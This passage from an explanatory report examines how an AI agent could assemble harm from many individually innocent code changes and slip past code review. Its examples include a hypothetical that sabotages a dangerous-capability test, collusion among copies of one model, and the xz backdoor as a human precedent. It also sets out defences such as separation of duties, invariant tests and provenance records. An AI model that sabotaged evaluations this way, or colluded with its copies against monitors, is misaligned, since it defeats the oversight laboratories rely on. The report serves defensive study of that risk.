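| How much AI contributes to high-stakes decisions | Concentrated risk | Fairly low |
| Incidents in which AI undermines oversight | Both kinds of risk | Somewhat higher |
| Faults that got past review | Diffuse risk | Highest |
| How researchers spend their time | Acceleration, and how much time goes to checking | Fairly low |
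| Number of researchers, use of compute, and spending on equipment compared with staff | Acceleration | Fairly low |

The most direct measure of diffuse faults takes the most effort, because someone has to recheck accepted work for mistakes that earlier reviewers missed. A company that collected only the easy measures would learn a lot about access and speed but much less about quality.

Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together. For example, more faults in AI's work and more use of AI in important decisions would be much more worrying together than either alone. They also suggest that companies compare automation in safety research with automation elsewhere. METR recommends tracking how much computing a company needs to reach a given level of performance, and how much it spends on research. These figures could show acceleration before AI can do the whole job.

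Outsiders currently depend on what companies choose to publish. Toner and colleagues call the available information patchy and would like governments to consider ways to make companies disclose more. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, perhaps with published totals for the whole industry, because some of the figures are commercially sensitive. Better figures may not end the disagreement about acceleration. The experts at Toner's workshop also disagreed about how AI research works, so two of them could accept the same figures and still make different predictions.

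## Harm assembled from changes that each look innocent

Measuring the total effect of many changes helps when each change adds a little harm, but much less when the changes do no harm until the last one is made. A careful reviewer could approve each change for good reasons, and any measurement before the last one would show nothing wrong.

Suppose a laboratory makes three changes in one summer that affect its test for dangerous abilities:

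1. The test now gives up on any question that takes longer than 60 seconds, so a stalled server can't hold up the whole run.
2. The test's long report, which listed unanswered questions, shrinks to one number: how many dangerous answers the model gave.
3. The model gets more time to reason, and now spends 90 seconds on each hard question.

Each change is reasonable by itself. But if the model gives dangerous answers only to hard questions, the three together make the test cut off every dangerous answer and report zero. Any two of the changes would have been harmless without the third, and the person who reviewed the last one had no reason to think about a time limit in another team's program.

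If S is the code before the summer, a reviewer who takes one change at a time finds S + c₁, S + c₂ and S + c₃ each acceptable, but S + c₁ + c₂ + c₃ is not. Changes reach a real codebase in some order, so a particular change always introduces the harm. A reviewer who judged the whole system after that change, not just the change itself, could in principle have refused it.

If an agent had planned the three changes, this would be assembled harm, which differs from other ways that code goes wrong:

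| Problem | Could a careful reviewer refuse a single change? | Would undoing one change end the harm? | Did anyone plan it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden flaw | Yes, if she finds it | Yes | Sometimes |
| Accidental interaction | Not by looking at it alone | Usually | No |
| Slow decline in quality | Rarely | No | Sometimes |
| Assembled harm | Not by looking at it alone | Usually | Yes |

Harmless-looking changes can combine to cause harm by accident in ordinary code. In *CrossCommitVuln-Bench*, Majumdar (2026) collected 15 serious security holes in Python software that each came from several such changes. Each hole took about three changes on average, and the time from first to last ranged from 21 days to almost four years, with a median of 58 days. Majumdar selected only cases of this kind, so the collection doesn't show how common they are. Someone planning harm has an advantage over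 chance because they can choose changes that suit the review process.

### Separation of duties

Accountants have long dealt with the same problem. Adding suppliers to a company's books and approving payments are both routine tasks, but an employee who can do both can invent a supplier and pay it. Companies therefore give the two tasks to different people, a rule known as *separation of duties*.

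David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought this rule into the theory of computer security in a 1987 paper. Military security was mostly about who could read secrets, while businesses cared more about who could alter records. The paper led to a workshop that October, which NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes.

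Clark and Wilson combined separation of duties with a second idea, the *well-formed transaction*. Employees change the books only through approved programs, and each program turns valid books into valid books:

if S is valid, then T(S) is valid, for every approved program T

If the books start out valid, they remain valid after any number of certified programs run in any order. This would solve the problem of harmful combinations, but someone has to certify every program first. A company can do that for a few dozen kinds of bookkeeping entry, but not for software engineering, where every change to the code is new.

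Separation of duties is easier to apply to engineering, but it works only if the people involved don't conspire. Clark and Wilson suggested picking people at random for each job, so that conspirators could work together only by chance. If two of 20 clerks are conspiring, a random pair has a 1 in 190 chance of being those two. But if a laboratory picks from copies of one model, and that model has a harmful aim, every possible pair is two conspirators. A laboratory that wants two independent parties needs two different models, or a model and a person.

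The security consultants Nash and Poland described a more flexible version from commercial practice. Under a *dynamic* separation of duties, any clerk can do either task, but nobody can do both for the same payment, so the computer has to record who did what. A laboratory could let an agent loosen a permission or write code that uses the permission, but not both. It should apply the rule to the model rather than the session, because otherwise a new copy of the agent would count as a different worker.

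### The xz Utils backdoor

The best-documented attempt of this kind by a human contributor involved xz Utils, a free compression package used in many Linux systems. In March 2024 the software developer Andres Freund disclosed that it contained a backdoor that would have let an attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in.

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the preparations back to October 2021, when a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch. Other useful patches followed, and they still look fine in hindsight. Lasse Collin, who maintained the project as an unpaid hobby, had little time for it. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about delays and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan could add changes directly by the end of 2022 and published a first release in March 2023. Jia Tan added the backdoor almost 28 months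 after the first patch.

The backdoor was hidden, and anyone who understood it would have refused it. But it depended on earlier steps that were hard to object to. Two changes in the summer of 2023, one presented as a speed-up and the other as a compatibility fix, could each have been innocent. The useful work mattered even more, because it earned Jia Tan the authority to publish releases. Someone planning harm has as much reason to build a good record as an honest contributor does. A laboratory that widens an agent's permissions because its first 1,000 changes were good is therefore relying on good evidence of the agent's skill but weak evidence of its intentions.

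Freund found the backdoor while running small performance tests, after review had missed it. According to Alden (2024) in *How the XZ backdoor works*, he noticed that failed remote logins took a lot of processor time and traced the cause from there. His report included timings, and Bachmeyer (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, recalls that the tampered server took significantly longer to respond. When Freund found the backdoor, the first affected release was 33 days old. The backdoor had reached several test versions of Linux and one regular distribution, but LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that he apparently found it before anyone could exploit it.

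Freund found the backdoor because he was measuring the behaviour of a whole system and investigated a small delay. He was also lucky, since he would not have noticed a backdoor that caused no delay.

### What an agent would need

To do something similar, an AI agent would need an aim that lasts from task to task, some memory of earlier steps, and changes that stay in place long enough.

A bounded subtask usually goes to a fresh copy of a model, which starts with only its instructions. Such copies can share a harmful tendency, but that falls far short of a plan for which change to make next. A harmful aim may also disappear when a laboratory replaces the model. With a new model every six months, a plan as long as Jia Tan's would have to persist across at least four models.

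Copies can pass on memories through shared storage, as OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face. A laboratory can close such channels, but it can't remove the code, and Carlucci and colleagues point out that an agent's merged code becomes part of what agents read in later tasks. An agent could also manage without memory if it noticed from the code alone that one more change would complete a dangerous combination. This would require more skill in a single session, but no long-term plan.

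In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) studied how long code changes last by tracking about 649,000 lines that people and agents had added to 215 open-source projects. They tracked each line for at least five months, until the end of 2025. With every accepted proposal weighted equally, 24.1% of the lines from closely supervised agents such as GitHub Copilot had changed by then, compared with 34.5% for people and 38.0% for Devin, a more autonomous agent.

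In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the same team (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) repeated the analysis in 88 ways and found that the comparison between agents and people depends partly on the method. Code from supervised agents lasted at least as long as human code in nearly all of the analyses. Devin's code seemed to change sooner under some methods, but the difference mostly disappeared once the team accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together. Most lines stayed unchanged for months, whoever wrote them, which matters more than the ranking for an agent with a long plan.

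Still, a plan with several steps needs all of them to last. Suppose each change independently has a 76% chance of lasting, roughly the figure for supervised agents. For a quick plan the chance might be nearer 88%, because only about half of the edits in the study came within 40 days.

| Changes the plan needs | All stay in place for months | All stay in place for 40 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 77% |
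| 5 | 25% | 53% |
| 10 | 6% | 28% |

The real chances are probably somewhat higher. Edits tend to cluster, so one rewrite may remove several of the changes in one set and leave other sets intact. The study also counted a line as changed after a one-character edit, which might not disrupt a plan.

### Reasons for doubt and for concern

A plan spread across many changes can fail because a reviewer rejects a step, a test fails, or a team drops a feature the plan depends on. The last of these nearly happened to the xz backdoor, which relied on a link between two pieces of software. Four weeks before the backdoor was publicly disclosed, a developer proposed removing that link as part of a routine clean-up, and colleagues accepted the proposal five days later. The change would apparently have defeated the attack even if no one had suspected it.

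But a failed step barely sets an attacker back if it looks innocent, because the attacker can try again. Suppose a plan has five steps and each attempt at a step succeeds half the time. The whole plan succeeds about 3% of the time with one attempt per step, and about 51% of the time with up to three. Retries give monitors more to examine, though each attempt may look like ordinary work.

Edits by other people, which can disrupt a harmful plan by accident, also protect laboratories less than they protect open-source projects. In the 215 projects, people made most of the later changes to agents' code by every measure Rahman and colleagues used. When an agent made the change, it was almost always the agent that had written the code. At Anthropic, Claude writes more than 90% of contributions, probably makes most of the later edits, and also reviews code. If Claude had a harmful aim, accidental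 disruption of its plan would most likely come from another copy of Claude.

The public evidence therefore gives some reason for concern, but it isn't enough to estimate how likely such a plan is. The xz case shows that a patient person can carry out most of such a plan, and the studies of open-source code show that agents' changes often stay in place long enough for it. Neither shows that a current agent would keep the same aim over many separate tasks.

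### Checking the state of the whole system

A laboratory can't review every combination of changes. If it accepts 400 changes a week, they form 79,800 pairs and about 10.6 million groups of three. Examining the resulting system once to check that certain properties still hold takes much less work.

An *invariant test* does this for one property that must stay true whatever else changes. In the summer example, the test could check that the number of questions answered equals the number asked. It would fail the first time the laboratory tested the slower model, whether an agent had planned the three changes or three teams had made them by accident. McCullough found that secure systems can leak once connected, which is another reason to test the assembled system.

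Such tests cover only the properties somebody thought of. They also need upkeep. Legitimate changes sometimes break them, and a person then has to reject the change or approve a new test, as with the reference batches for a data loader. Engineers who get too many false alarms may start approving exceptions without much thought.

Majumdar's results show why checking the whole codebase isn't enough without knowing what should be true of it. When two common scanning programs examined the changes one at a time, they gave a relevant warning about only two of the 15 security holes. Developers would probably ignore one of those warnings because it concerned changes labelled as security fixes. The other identified a minor fault but did not cover more than 200 entry points with no access check.

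Even with the whole codebase to examine, the scanners found only four. In four of the 15 cases, they didn't recognise the dangerous operation because it ran through a helper function that the project's own programmers had written. In three others the fault was a missing check, while the scanners look for dangerous code that is present. Testing an invariant such as "every page with private data requires a login" could reveal a missing check. Majumdar labelled all the cases alone and tried only two scanners, so better tools might find more.

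### Tracing and comparing related changes

A *provenance record* lists who or what wrote each change, for which task, and who approved it. Engineers can use it to gather changes that different reviewers saw months apart and, if they discover a harmful change, to find everything else from the same source. After Freund's discovery, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, returned to xz 5.4.5. That version had no known backdoor, but it came from the period when Jia Tan was publishing the releases.

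Accurate records are hard to keep. Rahman and colleagues checked 325 proposals that a public database attributed to agents. Agents had made all the substantial changes in 67% of them, agents and people had both contributed in 22%, and people had done all the work in 6%. The rest were unclear. A laboratory controls its own systems and could keep better records, but "written by Claude" would narrow a search very little if Claude wrote nearly everything, so the record also needs to include the model version, the session and the task.

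In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a review of related changes as part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They ask whether RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work beside people, could let an AI agent write the robots' code. They assume that the agent programs at least as well as the company's best reviewer, has read the code and the review rules, and can spread a harmful change over any number of proposals within three months.

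RobotCorp would analyse the agent's whole history of contributions for behaviour that no single change contains. It would also need several other safeguards:

- Every change must correspond to an approved requirement.
- Two people review each safety-relevant change, without seeing the agent's explanation at first, and neither of them gave the agent the task.
- Checking tools that the agent helped to write don't count as independent.
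- If RobotCorp confirms that the agent is scheming, it suspends the agent and withdraws all its work since the last verified version until someone has checked it again.

The last safeguard is practical when an agent has written only a small part of the code. A lab that withdrew three months of work by its main model might have little left to run, so it would need frequent verified versions to return to.

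Barrett and colleagues would test the review by planting harmful changes, each spread over two to five proposals. They would record how many of these changes the review catches, how often it raises a false alarm, and how many more proposals go by before it catches one. They concede that the method has no standard precedent, so nobody knows what success rate to expect. They have not run this test. RobotCorp is fictional, and the paper marks the evidence for this review as still to be gathered. The team ended up asking only whether the company should pay for more development.

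False alarms could be the main drawback. Suppose a laboratory checks 10,000 groups of related changes a month and wrongly flags 1% of them. If each of the 100 false alarms takes two hours to investigate, that is 200 hours of work a month. If one group in a million were really part of a harmful plan, engineers would investigate about 10,000 false alarms for every real case, and they would probably become careless long before they reached one.

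The laboratory also has to decide how far back to look. At least half of Majumdar's cases would fit within RobotCorp's three months, but the longest took almost four years and the xz preparations took more than two. A longer period brings in many more unrelated changes. One compromise is to keep the complete history only for code that controls permissions, training data and safety tests, where a harmful combination would matter most.

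Laboratories have published little that would help to settle these choices. Neither Carlucci and colleagues nor Barrett and colleagues had operational data from a real company. If RobotCorp's reviewers failed, physical limits on its robots would still hold, whatever code the robots ran. A laboratory can put similar limits on the computers an agent uses, but it has no such limit on what a model learns from altered training data.
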